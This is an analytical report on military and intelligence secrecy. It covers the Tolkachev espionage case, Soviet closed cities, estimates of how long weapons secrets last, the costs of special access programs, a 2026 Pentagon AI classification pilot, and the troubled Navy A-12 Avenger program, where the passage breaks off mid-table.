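His library card could have exposed him, because he had to sign for every document, including many unrelated to his own work. He also needed written permission for anything from another institute. He expected the KGB to check the library cards first if it suspected a leak, and in March 1981 he replaced his with a clean one forged by the CIA. The Soviet controls had the same weakness as the American need-to-know test. Someone had approved each request, but apparently nobody asked why one engineer wanted so many documents.

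In April 1983 security staff asked for a list of everyone with access to information about a fighter's target-recognition system. Tolkachev had given that information to the CIA the month before. He burned what he could of his spy equipment, and for several days he put a poison pill under his tongue whenever his boss called him in. Nothing happened, and he went on spying.

The CIA, meanwhile, had told Edward Lee Howard about Tolkachev to prepare him for a posting in Moscow. It fired Howard that same April after a routine security check, but he still knew about Tolkachev. The KGB arrested Tolkachev in 1985, and the Soviet Union executed him the following year. Royden has little doubt that Howard betrayed Tolkachev to the KGB. Aldrich Ames also gave the KGB Tolkachev's name.

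### What were the documents worth?

The U.S. Air Force estimated that Tolkachev had saved it roughly $2 billion in research and development, according to Dujmovic's 2016 review of David Hoffman's book *The Billion Dollar Spy*. The review dates this estimate to mid-1980 in one place and 1982 in another. If the earlier date is right, the estimate left out most of his career as a spy.

Savings like these are hard to measure, and both accounts come from people who worked for the CIA. The Air Force's response is a better sign of the documents' value. According to Royden, the Department of Defense told the CIA in December 1979 that Tolkachev's information had made the Air Force completely change its plans for a new fighter's electronics, a project worth millions of dollars. The CIA also judged that if Tolkachev were arrested, his information would stay useful for at least another eight to ten years,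 because the Soviet Union would need that long to design and field replacements.

Ben Fischer, a former CIA historian, has argued that the KGB invented the Tolkachev case to deceive the Americans, and that Tolkachev's institute was too far from his home for lunchtime trips. Hoffman, who had lived in Moscow, found the trip easy to make. A military official reported in 1979 that Tolkachev's first big delivery matched what the United States already knew from photographs and intercepted communications. A careful deception would also include true material, but the KGB would have had to give away years of real radar secrets to keep this one going.

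### The price inside the country

The historian Mark Harrison described the extra paperwork as "something akin to a secrecy tax" on government business (quoted in Siddiqi). In 1954 an engineer at a rocket institute near Moscow lost two copies of a report on missile guidance. A commission found that the report contained nothing secret, but because it bore a secret stamp, staff spent months searching their own institute and at least three others, and never found the copies.

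In 1969, engineers who had visited a machine-tool exhibition in Paris wrote a report of about 350 pages, which the ordinary typists typed. A new order had just made all such reports secret, so the First Department wanted the engineers to copy the report out by hand for the secret typing pool to retype. After the head of the enterprise intervened, the department settled for a stamp on the back of every page falsely stating that the secret pool had done the typing.

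The amount of research duplicated because of secrecy is harder to estimate, since repeated work leaves little trace in the archives. The Soviet Union had two bomb-design laboratories, in Sarov and Snezhinsk, but the United States also had two, partly to encourage competition. The permission rule that Tolkachev complained about probably caused more waste, because an engineer might have found it easier to repeat another institute's work than to ask for it. Secrecy also kept some high-level officials uninformed. During the arms-control talks that began in 1969, a Soviet general asked the Americans not to discuss Soviet weapons in front of the civilians in his own delegation, as John Newhouse recounts in *Cold Dawn* (1973).

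Secrecy also slowed civilian industry. One institute in the 1980s designed photocopiers for civilian use and had only a small unit working on defense contracts. Fear of leaks still dominated its 1987 annual report, and the institute required more paperwork to deal with suppliers, attend meetings and take notes.

People living near these secret sites suffered most. On September 29, 1957, a tank of radioactive waste exploded at the plutonium plant in what is now Ozersk. The authorities eventually moved more than 10,000 people out of the contaminated area, but the Soviet government did not admit the accident until 1989. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian government acknowledged the military's role only in 1992. The CIA had received reports of both events long before those admissions.

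### After 1991

When the Soviet Union collapsed, government orders for weapons fell sharply, and cities that had supplied only the government had little else to sell. The uranium plant at Zelenogorsk spent $215 million on equipment to make magnetic tape for audio and video. Rumyantsev and Kholodov write that most of the nuclear complex's civilian products found few buyers, which they blame on the collapsing economy, high overheads and managers who had never needed to study a market. The plants that succeeded were mostly those that changed least, such as the ones that diluted bomb uranium into reactor fuel for the United States.

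Russia gave companies tax breaks for registering in the closed cities. In 1997 outside businesses registered in Sarov received 246 billion rubles, three times the 82 billion that went to the city's budget. The weapons laboratory owed its staff 100 billion rubles in unpaid wages.

The United States worried that impoverished weapons scientists would sell their knowledge abroad. Its Nuclear Cities Initiative had spent $15.9 million by December 2000, about 70 percent of it in the United States. The program's projects employed about 370 people, many of them part-time, while Russian officials wanted 30,000 to 50,000 new jobs. GAO reported that most of the scientists the program paid were also still working on Russian weapons of mass destruction. The nuclear cities were dependent but not destitute. Registered unemployment was only about 2 percent at the end of 2000, and by 2002 nuclear workers again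 earned well above the average Russian income.

### What is still closed?

Russia had 45 closed cities in 2009 and 38 in 2019, according to Siddiqi, who attributes the changes to administrative definitions rather than events in the towns. Aftergood (2011), in *Russia's Closed Cities as Tourist Destinations*, reported 42, which belonged to the Ministry of Defense, the atomic energy corporation Rosatom and the space agency. Armed patrols still guarded them, and the easiest way to get a pass was to have close relatives inside.

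All ten nuclear cities remain closed, although a plan from the early 2000s would have opened several. In December 2026, Riccardi reported in *Sarov, il cuore dell'arsenale nucleare della Russia* that Sarov was still off limits to foreigners and non-residents. Sarov's population has grown to about 93,000, while Ozersk's has fallen to about 75,000. Alice Lugen, who wrote a book on the closed cities, told Radio Kraków that residents welcome international tension because war brings their factories more orders and higher pay.

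Accidents no longer stay secret for decades. *Из-за нештатной ситуации в ядерном центре в Сарове погибли пять сотрудников* (BFM.ru, 2026) reports that five employees of the Sarov laboratory died on December 3, 2026, at a site that does non-nuclear work, and that the laboratory's press office confirmed the deaths the next day. But the government is still adding rules. *Особый режим для военных городков* (Кнейс, 2026), published that same week, reports a new decree on who may live in, visit or do business in closed military settlements.

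## How long do secret weapons programs stay secret?

The CIA heard of the 1957 nuclear waste explosion long before the Soviet government admitted it. A secret can end at different times for different people. For a weapons program, four clocks start when officials approve the work:

- The discovery clock stops when a rival's intelligence service knows that the program exists.
- The publicity clock stops when the public knows.
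- The admission clock stops when the government confirms it.
- The imitation clock stops when a rival can build something equivalent.

Foreign intelligence services can read newspapers, so they should discover a secret program no later than the public does. Other countries may imitate the weapon decades before or after the government officially admits that the program exists.

### Dates for ten programs

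The start date below is the year a program was approved or the year of its main contract. For the two fighter demonstrators, it is the year of the study that led to them. "By" precedes the latest plausible year. "Unknown" marks events with no firm date, some of which may never have happened.

| Program | Start | Rival discovered it | Public learned of it | Government admitted it | Rival had an equivalent |
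|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 1942 | By 1943 | 1945 | 1945 | 1949 |
| U-2 | 1954 | 1956 | 1960 | 1960 | Unknown |
| Corona | 1958 | 1959 (launches only) | 1959 (launches only) | 1995 | 1962 |
| A-12 | 1959 | By 1964 | 1964 | 1964 (Air Force versions) | Unknown |
| F-117 | 1978 | By 1986 | By 1986 | 1988 | By 2017 |
| B-2 | 1981 | Before the contract | Before the contract | 1981 | Unknown |
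| RQ-170 | Unknown | By 2009 | 2009 | 2009 | Unknown |
| Stealth Black Hawk | Unknown | By 2011 | 2011 | Unknown | Unknown |
| First fighter demonstrator | 2014 | By 2020 | 2020 | 2020 | Unknown |
| Second fighter demonstrator | 2014 | By 2025 | 2025 | 2025 | Unknown |

The date of an official admission is a poor guide to how long a rival stayed behind. The United States admitted Corona 33 years after the Soviet Union had begun flying its own camera satellites, but it admitted the F-117 about 29 years before China's J-20 stealth fighter entered service in 2017. The Soviet Union already had the rockets it needed for a camera satellite, while China had to build up the factories and skills for a stealth fighter. The 2017 date is only an upper limit on when China could have matched the F-117, because the J-20 is a more demanding aircraft and China might have managed a crude equivalent of the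 F-117 earlier if it had wanted one.

The discovery dates are the least reliable in the table, because an intelligence service that learns a secret usually hides the fact to protect its source. The U-2 has a firm date only because the Soviet government protested. Most of the other discovery dates are the years the programs became public, and the rival may have known much earlier.

A government can also admit to only part of a program. President Johnson's 1964 announcement revealed the Air Force's versions of the A-12 but not the CIA's aircraft. When an A-12 crashed in January 1967 and killed its pilot, the Air Force told the press that an SR-71 was missing, according to Robarge. The SR-71 was one of the Air Force versions that the public already knew about, so it served as cover for the CIA's aircraft.

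### The fighter demonstrators

On March 21, 2025, President Trump announced that Boeing would develop the F-47, the Air Force's next fighter. The same day, DARPA (2025) disclosed that Boeing and Lockheed Martin had designed two experimental aircraft to reduce the risks of building it. One had first flown in 2019 and the other in 2022, and each had logged several hundred hours.

The public already knew about the earlier aircraft because Will Roper, the Air Force's head of acquisition, had said in September 2020 that a demonstrator had flown. The 2022 aircraft was new to the public, according to TWZ (2025), though pilots had been flying it for more than two years. A secret jet can therefore still fly without the public learning what it is.

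Frank Kendall started the project as the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer and later ran the Air Force. TWZ's *Major F-47 Revelations Were Just Dropped By Former Air Force Secretary* summarizes an interview in which he and a former colleague described the project as a $1 billion effort by DARPA, the Air Force and the Navy. Kendall wanted rival companies to compete again after years of Lockheed's dominance in fighters. He also said the companies built the demonstrators after 2017 and that neither was a prototype of the production fighter.

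Officials announced the 2022 aircraft themselves, so it became publicly known and officially acknowledged on the same day. They disclosed little else. DARPA illustrated its announcement with an artist's rendering of the F-47 and did not describe the shape or performance of either demonstrator.

The table lists imitation as "unknown" because outsiders can't tell whether China's two new fighters match the American aircraft, or whether the Chinese designers knew anything about the demonstrators. National Security Journal dates the Chinese fighters' first documented flights to December 26, 2024, about three months before the American announcement.

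### The Pentagon's estimate of one to five years

A task force of senior scientists at the Defense Science Board (1970), which advises the Department of Defense, tried to estimate how long technical secrets in general last. The physicist Frederick Seitz led the group, and its members included Edward Teller, who helped invent the hydrogen bomb.

The panel guessed that tightly controlled information would stay secret for perhaps five years on average. It advised officials not to rely on secrecy for more than one year when the information was vital. The panel was more pessimistic in its summary, where it wrote that classified information was unlikely to stay secure for as long as five years and that it was "more reasonable to assume" others would know it in as little as one. It expected rivals to learn secrets through independent discovery as well as spying.

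The panel itself called its estimate a guess, and its report does not count how many secrets were kept or lost. The panel relied on prominent examples, such as how quickly the Soviet Union learned about the wartime bomb project. It also argued that secrecy had not long delayed Britain or China in developing hydrogen bombs. Britain tested one in 1957 and China in 1967, five and fifteen years after the first American test. Fifteen years is a long delay, although China tested its hydrogen bomb less than three years after its first atomic bomb.

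The panel thought nobody could hide the most important discoveries, such as the fact that an atomic bomb works. It thought detailed drawings and special manufacturing techniques were easier to keep secret, so it wanted most research left open and secrecy concentrated on the stages close to production. It proposed releasing most technical information after one to five years. The schedule then in use for much Top Secret technical information called for full release after twelve years. The panel warned that even a well-kept secret would give only a temporary lead unless another advance followed.

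The F-117 fits this account fairly well. The theory behind it was already in print, and news that stealth worked came out within two years of the main contract, but the aircraft's shape stayed hidden from the public for ten years and parts of its manufacturing for longer. The Seitz panel might still have objected to how the Air Force protected it, because the panel believed that special access limits were more likely than not to seriously impede difficult technical programs. It had examined only one such case, a laser project called Eighth Card, and concluded that the Pentagon should never have applied special access to it.

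### A formula for leaks

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, replaced guesswork with a formula. He wanted to test claims such as a faked moon landing, which would require thousands of people to stay silent. His formula gives the chance *L* that someone inside a group has exposed its secret after *t* years:

*L* = 1 − e^(−*t*φ), where φ = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

*N* is the number of people who know the secret, and *p* is the chance that each of them exposes it in a given year. The chance that a particular person keeps the secret for a year is 1 − *p*, and the chance that all of them do is (1 − *p*)^*N*. The chance that at least one person exposes it during the year is therefore φ = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

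Grimes estimated the leak rate, *p*, from three scandals. Edward Snowden exposed PRISM, an internet surveillance program run by the National Security Agency (NSA), in 2013. In the Tuskegee study, government doctors withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis. The FBI's forensic laboratory kept using unsound methods after one of its scientists had complained. For each case, Grimes assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least 50 percent by the time the secret came out, then calculated the lowest leak rate consistent with that assumption.

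The last column applies each rate to a weapons program in which 5,000 people know the secret for ten years.

| Case | People assumed to know | Years to exposure | Leaks per million people per year | Chance that the weapons program leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 | 18% |
| Tuskegee study | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 | 19% |
| FBI laboratory | 500 | 6 | 245 | 99.9% |

At the PRISM rate, the annual chance of exposure for 5,000 people, φ, is 1 − (1 − 0.00000409)^5,000, or about 0.020. The chance of exposure over ten years is then 1 − e^(−0.202), or 18 percent. At the FBI rate, exposure over the same period is almost certain. A manager could therefore use the same formula to argue that the secret will probably last or that it almost certainly won't, depending on which rate they choose.

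The number of people matters as much as the rate. If only 40 people know the secret, as in the imaginary coating program, the chance of a leak in ten years is between 0.2 and 9 percent. Ross (2022) similarly argues in *Can You Keep a Secret?* that the likelihood of leaks cannot rule out a conspiracy by a small group that never needs to recruit anyone else.

### The published correction

PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016) show readers arguing about the mathematics within days of publication. The formula works if the number of people stays constant, but Grimes had also applied it to groups that shrink as members die. For one group of 5,000, his curve showed the chance of exposure rising to 38 percent after 29 years and then falling. The chance cannot fall, because a secret that has come out cannot become secret again.

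Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, replaced the formula for changing groups with one that adds up the risk from each moment:

*L* = 1 − e^(−∫φ(*s*) d*s*), with the integral running from 0 to *t*

The correction does not change the results for a constant 5,000 people, but it matters for a weapons program because people who leave still know the secret. Suppose the program keeps 5,000 posts filled and replaces 500 people each year. After ten years, 10,000 people have learned the secret. At the PRISM rate, the chance of a leak within those ten years is 26 percent instead of 18, if those who have left are as likely to talk as those still inside.

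Because φ is a probability and cannot exceed 1, the corrected formula still caps the chance of exposure in the first year at 63 percent, even for a million people who are all likely to talk. The resulting error is negligible for 5,000 people at the PRISM rate.

### How well does the formula fit a weapons program?

The fitted rates depend heavily on how many people knew. Grimes counted the NSA's entire staff for PRISM, although he accepted that far fewer probably knew about it. He chose the larger number because spreading one leak over more people gives a lower rate, which makes his case against conspiracy theories harder to prove. If only 1,000 people knew, the rate is 30 times higher, and the chance that the 5,000-person program leaks within ten years rises from 18 to 99 percent.

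Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that the three cases have little in common. The Tuskegee researchers, for example, published their work in medical journals, so it was never secret in the way a surveillance program is. All three were also scandals, exposed by people who thought the work was wrong. An engineer working on a radar-absorbing coating is less likely to think so. Special access programs also vet their staff and can prosecute those who talk. These differences suggest a lower leak rate for weapons programs, though nobody has measured it.

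The formula also treats people as independent and identical. But one disclosure makes others more likely, because reporters start calling and insiders feel they have less to protect. Several news organizations reported on stealth within days of one another in August 1980. Compartments lower the risk, since most of the 5,000 could give away only part of the secret. Hagen cites Fletcher Prouty, a former liaison officer between the military and the CIA, who described dividing up plans for this reason.

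Grimes counted only exposure by insiders, whether deliberate or accidental, and said so. Weapons also leave physical traces. Soviet radar operators detected the U-2 without help from anyone at Lockheed, and the 1986 crash near Bakersfield drew reporters to the F-117. The formula therefore leaves out much of the risk of exposure once an aircraft has begun flying.

For a weapons program, the formula's most important limitation is that it covers only the time until the public learns the secret. An engineer can quietly sell a design to a foreign government while the public may learn nothing for years, so the 18 percent figure is not the chance that a rival finds out.

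Finally, Hagen points out that many conspiracies need only temporary secrecy to succeed, and the same may be true of a weapons program. If the 5,000 people put their weapon into service after six years, a leak in the ninth year may do little harm.

### The secrets nobody can count

Every estimate so far comes mainly from secrets that eventually became public. Suppose ten programs start in the same year. Five become public after 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 years, and the other five are still secret after 20. An outsider who averages the known cases gets seven years. The true average is at least 13.5 years, and that minimum rises for as long as the other five stay secret.

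The table of ten programs includes only those whose secrets have come out, so its publicity and admission times are probably too short. The effect is strongest for recent work, because a program that began in 2014 can appear only if its secret lasted less than about twelve years. The discovery times may be too long, because rivals rarely announce what their spies have found. The imitation times may also be too long, because they run until a rival's equivalent appears, and the rival may have been able to build one years earlier.

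The Seitz panel's members had seen secrets that outsiders had not, but they could not know about every successful act of Soviet spying. Undetected spying would have made their estimate of how long secrets last too high, while relying on famous leaks would have made it too low, because secrets that stay safe don't become famous examples. The size of either error is unknown.

Because Grimes used exposed cases, his leak rates are too high and his predicted lifetimes for secrets are too short. He acknowledged the problem but thought that his high estimates of how many people knew each secret more than offset it. That may be true, but nobody can check it from his data. Hagen replies that nobody can calculate what share of secrets come out without knowing how many have stayed hidden.

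Survival analysis is a standard statistical method that doctors use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. It would count a program that is still secret after 20 years as having lasted at least 20 years, instead of leaving it out. This requires a list of every program, including the hidden ones, and in 1988 GAO found that no office in the Department of Defense could produce one. The department's central office now numbers each new proposal, so it could probably make such a count for the publicity and admission clocks. For the discovery clock, it would also need to know everything that foreign intelligence services have learned.

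## What do compartments cost in money, time and duplicated work?

DoD would have trouble working out what it costs to protect its special access programs. The Joint Security Commission's *Redefining Security* (1994) complained that defense agencies' and contractors' accounts were not designed to show security spending. Contractors usually put much of the cost into general overhead, and no rule required them to report it separately. One government organization estimated that a tracking system for its own contractors alone would cost $12 million to set up and $8 million a year to run. In fiscal year 1993, Congress cut the main intelligence budget by 0.5 percent, frustrated that the agencies could not justify what they spent on security.

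The Joint Security Commission's *Understanding Security Costs*, a chapter of the same report, gives rough ranges for direct costs such as guards, locks and document clerks. The table's last column applies these ranges to an imaginary project that spends $100 million a year.

| Kind of work | Security's share of operating costs | Cost for the imaginary project |
|---|---|---|
| Unclassified | 0.5–1% | $0.5 million to $1 million |
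| Collateral or acknowledged | 1–3% | $1 million to $3 million |
| Unacknowledged | 3–10% | $3 million to $10 million |

One SAP manager told the commission that security could take as much as 40 percent of operating costs, but that is one person's estimate. The ranges suggest that hiding a program's existence adds the most to security costs, especially if the program uses cover. They can't show how much a compartment adds by itself, because the commission grouped acknowledged programs with collateral work.

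Surveys of contractors found that wages for security staff accounted for 60 to 80 percent of the direct cost, and buildings and equipment for another 10 to 30 percent.

### The government's totals

The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) has estimated what the whole government spends on protecting classified information. The National Archives' *2005 Report on Cost Estimates for Security Classification Activities* put the total at $7.7 billion for fiscal year 2005, nearly half of it for information technology. By fiscal year 2017 the total had passed $18.39 billion, according to infoDOCKET's *NARA's Information Security Oversight Office Releases Annual Report to the President* (2018). FCW's *Why it's time for a major tech overhaul of the classification system* (2018) reports that contractors spent another $1.5 billion and that the government's own spending had almost doubled since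 2009.

These totals cover every classified document, guard and secure computer, without separating out the share spent on SAPs. The 2005 figure leaves out the CIA, which had classified its own costs, and contractors, whose costs were estimated separately from a sample. In its report for fiscal year 2018, ISOO said reforming how it collected data would take several years. It still analyzes agencies' spending, but ClearanceJobs, writing about the fiscal 2024 report, said the recent numbers showed how volatile such figures can be. The 2017 total is enough to show that classification costs the government billions of dollars a year, but it is too crude for judging whether any particular control is worth the money.

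### Detours, telephones and alarmed drawers

The Joint Security Commission compared security costs to an iceberg, with inefficiency and lost opportunities below the waterline. It could not measure these hidden losses, but it collected examples.

A defense firm on the West Coast regularly had to send people to a secret site near Boston. To hide the firm's connection with the site, the program manager made them change planes on the way. Another contractor wanted to move 170 employees onto a Defense Intelligence Agency contract. All of them had clearances on record, but the agency demanded new personal histories and judged every case again. It processed 32 people in six months, a rate at which all 170 would have taken more than two and a half years. A third contractor had 200 telephones that hid its links to the government, alongside more than 300 secure telephones and lines for other classified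 contracts, according to *Classification Management*.

Much of this waste came from inconsistent rules. Each SAP manager could set the security requirements for that program, so a company with several programs had to meet several standards in the same building. One manager wanted an alarm on each drawer of a five-drawer safe, although the room already had an alarm and the site had a fence and roving guards. In another building, two SAPs required both shielding against stray electronic signals and complete separation from each other. This doubled the cost of a renovation to $3 million and only kept two American programs from picking up each other's signals, according to the Joint Security Commission's *Physical, Technical, and Procedural Security*.

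The commission found no documented case of a foreign agent breaking into a classified area inside the United States. Most past losses involved people with clearances who were allowed past the barriers. The commission concluded that domestic physical security was often excessive. Strong barriers may have prevented break-ins, but that possibility would hardly justify putting five alarms on one safe.

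Inspections also multiplied. A contractor with six SAPs might have six inspections, each with its own requirements. One company had 26 inspections in ten months of 1993, and inspectors were on its premises for 99 of 210 workdays. Another had cut its staff by 38 percent and its documents by 68 percent, yet the time inspectors spent at its five sites rose from 480 hours to 1,413 in a year. Fewer than 1 percent of the Defense Investigative Service's inspections ended in an unsatisfactory rating.

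The commission wanted to abolish routine reinspections and keep only random visits and those prompted by an incident or threat. GAO, however, thought regular outside inspections might have prevented Lockheed's problems with lost documents. Lockheed had too few inspections of one program, while the companies that complained to the commission had too many inspectors asking for different things. A single competent inspector would have helped in both cases. DoD's plan to let each authority choose its own SAP inspectors by 2029 could again create conflicting demands for companies that work for several authorities, unless those authorities accept one another's results.

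### Why programs multiply

An official who opens a compartment gains control over who sees the work, while much of the burden falls on contractors and on other agencies that could have used the information. Officials gain little by closing a compartment and will take the blame if a secret then leaks. These incentives could cause compartments to accumulate even if everyone involved acted in good faith.

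According to the Joint Security Commission, many people believed that offices also created SAPs for reasons that had little to do with protecting secrets. These were to build up a specialized group of experts, simplify purchasing, limit oversight and so speed up development. GAO (1984), summarizing its earlier audit, reported that DoD had removed some contracts from normal security inspection ("carve-outs") for reasons other than security, and that nobody was inspecting some of the other carve-outs.

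That audit, GAO's *Further Improvements Needed in Department of Defense Oversight of Special Access* (1983), recommended that every part of DoD list its carve-out contracts once a year and justify again any that it renewed. GAO's records show that DoD carried this out, but the services often failed to send in their reports. DoD rejected a recommendation to make the Defense Investigative Service responsible for inspecting all the rooms where DoD contractors kept compartmented intelligence.

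The commission also found that when ordinary researchers elsewhere in the government made comparable advances, some SAP managers did not accept this as a reason to lift the special controls. If a program was unacknowledged, people working on the same technology might not know it existed, and the government could pay several times for the same invention. Lockheed's work on the A-12's radar echo nearly went to waste because DARPA did not know about it when choosing companies for its stealth study.

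Outsiders cannot tell whether the number of SAPs is still growing. The commission's count of over a hundred DoD SAPs dates from 1994, and the earlier figures measure other things, such as contracts or approvals. DoD does not publish how many people are read into its SAPs.

Limits on the number of people with access did not always work. When one program manager refused to add billets (access slots), a government supervisor reused one billet for several people. He briefed an engineer, gave him a problem to think about, debriefed him at once, and then did the same with the next person. A few weeks later he briefed them all again, one by one, to collect their answers. The program's records would have shown one person with access at a time, although the whole group knew the secret.

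Two recent reforms addressed these problems. At the end of 2023, Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks signed a new classification policy for military space programs, replacing one about 20 years old. John Plumb, the Pentagon's head of space policy, said the old rules had made it hard to work with allies and even with other parts of the U.S. government. He hoped to move information out of special access programs (SAPs) to ordinary Top Secret. The 2024 instruction on SAPs covers the whole department and encourages placing new secrets under existing umbrella programs.

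Grouping programs under umbrella programs could reduce duplication, because someone who can see everything under the umbrella may notice two teams working on the same problem. It could also reduce the number of top-level programs without opening any existing compartments. Outsiders would need counts of both programs and compartments from before and after 2024 to tell which had happened.

### What people could not learn

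The best-known story about how compartments affect the people inside them comes from the physicist Richard Feynman's talk "Los Alamos from Below". At Los Alamos, young soldiers with technical training ran calculations for the atomic bomb on punched-card machines, and nobody had told them what the numbers were for. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, got permission from the security staff for Feynman to explain. After he did, the soldiers started working at night and inventing better methods. They had solved three problems in the previous nine months, and they solved nine in the next three, nine times the rate.

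The change in speed probably had more than one cause. Feynman had recently taken over the group, and the soldiers had more practice by then. He was also telling the story some 30 years later. Still, people who know what a calculation is for can see which steps matter and which errors are harmless, so the explanation plausibly made a large difference.

The economist Daniel Gross studied the effect on people outside the compartment in *The Consequences of Invention Secrecy* (2019). During World War II, the U.S. Patent Office ordered inventors to keep more than 11,000 patent applications secret, many of them in fields such as radar and electronics. It lifted nearly all the orders when the war ended. Gross found that the orders kept the technology out of public view, but also reduced and delayed later inventions that built on it and made it harder to turn the inventions into products. Officials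 chose which applications to seal, so the secret inventions may have differed from the others in ways that are hard to correct for. The study is still broader evidence than Feynman's story about one room, because it covers thousands of cases.

Compartments also made it harder for commanders to get intelligence. During the 1991 Gulf War, one officer could get so little usable intelligence that he regularly flew two captains to American bases in Europe, where they had material released from its compartments and brought back as much paper as they could carry. A senior officer on the Joint Staff told the Joint Security Commission that the military treated some of its capabilities as "pearls too precious to wear".

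A more recent failure involved safety planning. In 2006 DoD began listing the buildings, networks and factories that its missions depended on, so that specialists could check how well each would survive an attack, a flood or a power failure. GAO's *Defense Critical Infrastructure* (2008) found that the Joint Staff had asked only for collateral information, which is classified but not compartmented. The Defense Intelligence Agency therefore held back a list of more than 80 critical assets. The agency responsible for defense contractors reported no assets connected with SAPs.

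The officials in charge of the plan were not read into any SAP and did not expect to be. DoD's rule at the time was that a person had to "materially and directly contribute" to a program to get access, and protecting its factory from hazards such as hurricanes apparently did not qualify. The Defense Intelligence Agency assessed secret sites separately, but it looked mainly at leaks and human threats such as terrorism. If one plant made an essential part for a secret aircraft, DoD might therefore have guarded the blueprints well without considering what would happen if the plant burned down. DoD generally agreed with GAO's recommendations, and during the audit the Joint Staff started asking for the intelligence assets, but it had taken no similar step for SAPs.

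### Does secrecy make projects faster?

But compartments can also save time. Small, sealed teams developed the U-2 and the F-117 quickly, partly because of secrecy. For instance, it let the CIA hire Lockheed without competing bids. Secrecy also limits how many people can ask for a briefing, a study or a design change.

But these projects were small as well as secret, and Kelly Johnson's rules for the Skunk Works required both. The history of stealth allows a rough test of the two separately, because the small team came before the tight secrecy. Overholser's team wrote its radar program and Lockheed won the design competition while security was still light, so a small team did most of the inventing without much secrecy. Special access came afterward and brought long waits for clearances.

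The Air Force developed the YF-16, the prototype of the F-16 fighter, openly, with a small team and little paperwork. It first flew less than two years after the contract, and the secret stealth prototype Have Blue took a similarly short time to fly after Lockheed won its competition. Stealth was the harder problem, so the comparison isn't exact, but it shows that a team could work that fast without secrecy.

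Large secret projects had many of the usual problems. The A-12 and F-117 programs each employed thousands of people, and both ran over budget.

Small size and freedom from routine reviews probably produced most of the speed. Secrecy was a convenient way to get that freedom, since an office that is not allowed to know about a project cannot insist on reviewing it. Congress and the Pentagon can also exempt an open project from purchasing rules, and outsiders can then still see how it is going. The evidence comes from a handful of aircraft, most of them famous because they succeeded, and projects that failed partly because of secrecy are much harder to find.

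### Secure rooms and automatic classification in 2026

Some companies are now shut out of secret work because they lack a suitable room. According to ClearanceJobs, basic security for a compartmented intelligence room adds at least $50 per square foot to normal construction costs, and high-end security can add $1,000 or more. For a modest 1,000-square-foot room, the added cost is $50,000 to $1 million. Agencies want to see a secure room before they award the work, but a small firm may need the income from that work to pay for the room.

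On September 3, 2026, the Pentagon announced the Secure Space Network, a project to build about 50 mobile rooms for classified work and place them at military bases and industrial sites around the country. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon kicks off pursuit of mobile SCIFs to aid defense companies* that officials described the cost and delay of building permanent rooms as a barrier to new suppliers. The Department of War (2026) also wants the project to create enough manufacturing capacity to produce more rooms quickly if demand grows.

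Fifty rooms is an average of one per state, so companies will have to share. Each company will also still need its own government clearance, as Holland & Knight (2026) pointed out, and cleared employees to work in the room. The new rooms are meant for compartmented intelligence, so each SAP would also have to accept a room for its own use. In 1994, a contractor told the Joint Security Commission that intelligence agencies usually approved sharing a room within two or three days, while SAP offices took four to six months. If SAP offices are still that slow, delivering rooms by truck will save companies little time on SAP work.

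A month later, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a trial of AI for deciding what is classified. In his memo of October 5, he blamed existing procedures for incorrect classifications and for "trapping vital data in stovepipes" (Lawrence, 2026, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*). The department has six months to start a small deployment of an Air Force system called the Automated Classification Management Environment. If the trial works, the system will become the single reference for all of DoD's original classification decisions, which specially designated officials now make. The Air Force has said that hundreds of officials use outdated tools for this work and that DoD has a backlog of about 140 million paper pages.

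In fiscal year 2024, ISOO examined nine security classification guides from three agencies and found faults in eight, according to its *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025). Three of the guides gave no specific reasons for classifying information or left too much of the decision to the reader.

Josh Wallin, who studies military AI at the Center for a New American Security, told Lawrence that automation could reduce such mistakes and help information move faster. He also warned that the system could make errors on a larger scale, and that an adversary might piece together a secret from many individually harmless facts. The Pentagon did not immediately say which AI models it would use.

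Most of the costs the Joint Security Commission described came from separate access lists, rooms and inspections, so labeling documents more accurately would not remove them. A system that could find duplicated work across special access programs would have to hold information from all of them. That would make it useful to the department, but it would also put in one place the secrets that the compartments were supposed to keep apart.

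## Did secrecy hide overruns and failures from those meant to check them?

The best-documented case of a special access program (SAP) whose overseers missed serious problems is the Navy's A-12 Avenger II, a carrier-based stealth attack aircraft unrelated to the CIA's A-12 spy plane. The Navy spent almost $3 billion on it and never received an aircraft.

The A-12 was meant to replace the A-6, an attack plane whose wings were cracking. It was a special access program from the start, but Congress knew about it and in December 1987, weeks before the main contract, required regular cost reports on it.

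### A price ceiling on an unbuilt aircraft

In January 1988, the Navy hired McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics to develop the A-12 and build eight test aircraft. According to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Review of the A-12 Aircraft Program* (1991), the target price was $4.379 billion, made up of $3.981 billion in costs and $398 million in profit. The ceiling was $4.777 billion. Between target and ceiling, the two sides split extra costs 60/40. If the government took the larger share, as is usual, the price in billions of dollars for an actual cost *C* above the target was

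price = 4.379 + 0.6 × (*C* − 3.981), up to a maximum of 4.777

The price would reach the ceiling at a cost of about $4.64 billion, and the companies would pay every dollar beyond that.

Such a contract suits a product the maker already understands. The A-12 needed advanced composite materials that neither company had enough experience with, and its schedule allowed nine months from design to assembly instead of the usual fourteen, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the A-12 Went Down* (1991). The design was 8,000 pounds overweight. When officials asked in December 1990 whether every deficiency could be corrected, the companies replied that "Mother [N]ature" would not allow it, according to the Federal Circuit's *McDonnell Douglas Corporation and General Dynamics Corporation v. United States* (2009).

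The contract also gave the companies a reason to make optimistic cost forecasts. They received monthly payments of up to 80 percent of their allowable costs, but those payments had to shrink once the forecast cost exceeded the ceiling. Government auditors later found $227 million in overpayments through July 1990, which they blamed mainly on unacceptable cost forecasts.

### The warnings

| Date | Who made the forecast | Forecast compared with the ceiling |
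|---|---|---|
| July 1989 | A Navy cost analyst | About $200 million over |
| October 1989 | The Pentagon comptroller's staff | $500 million over |
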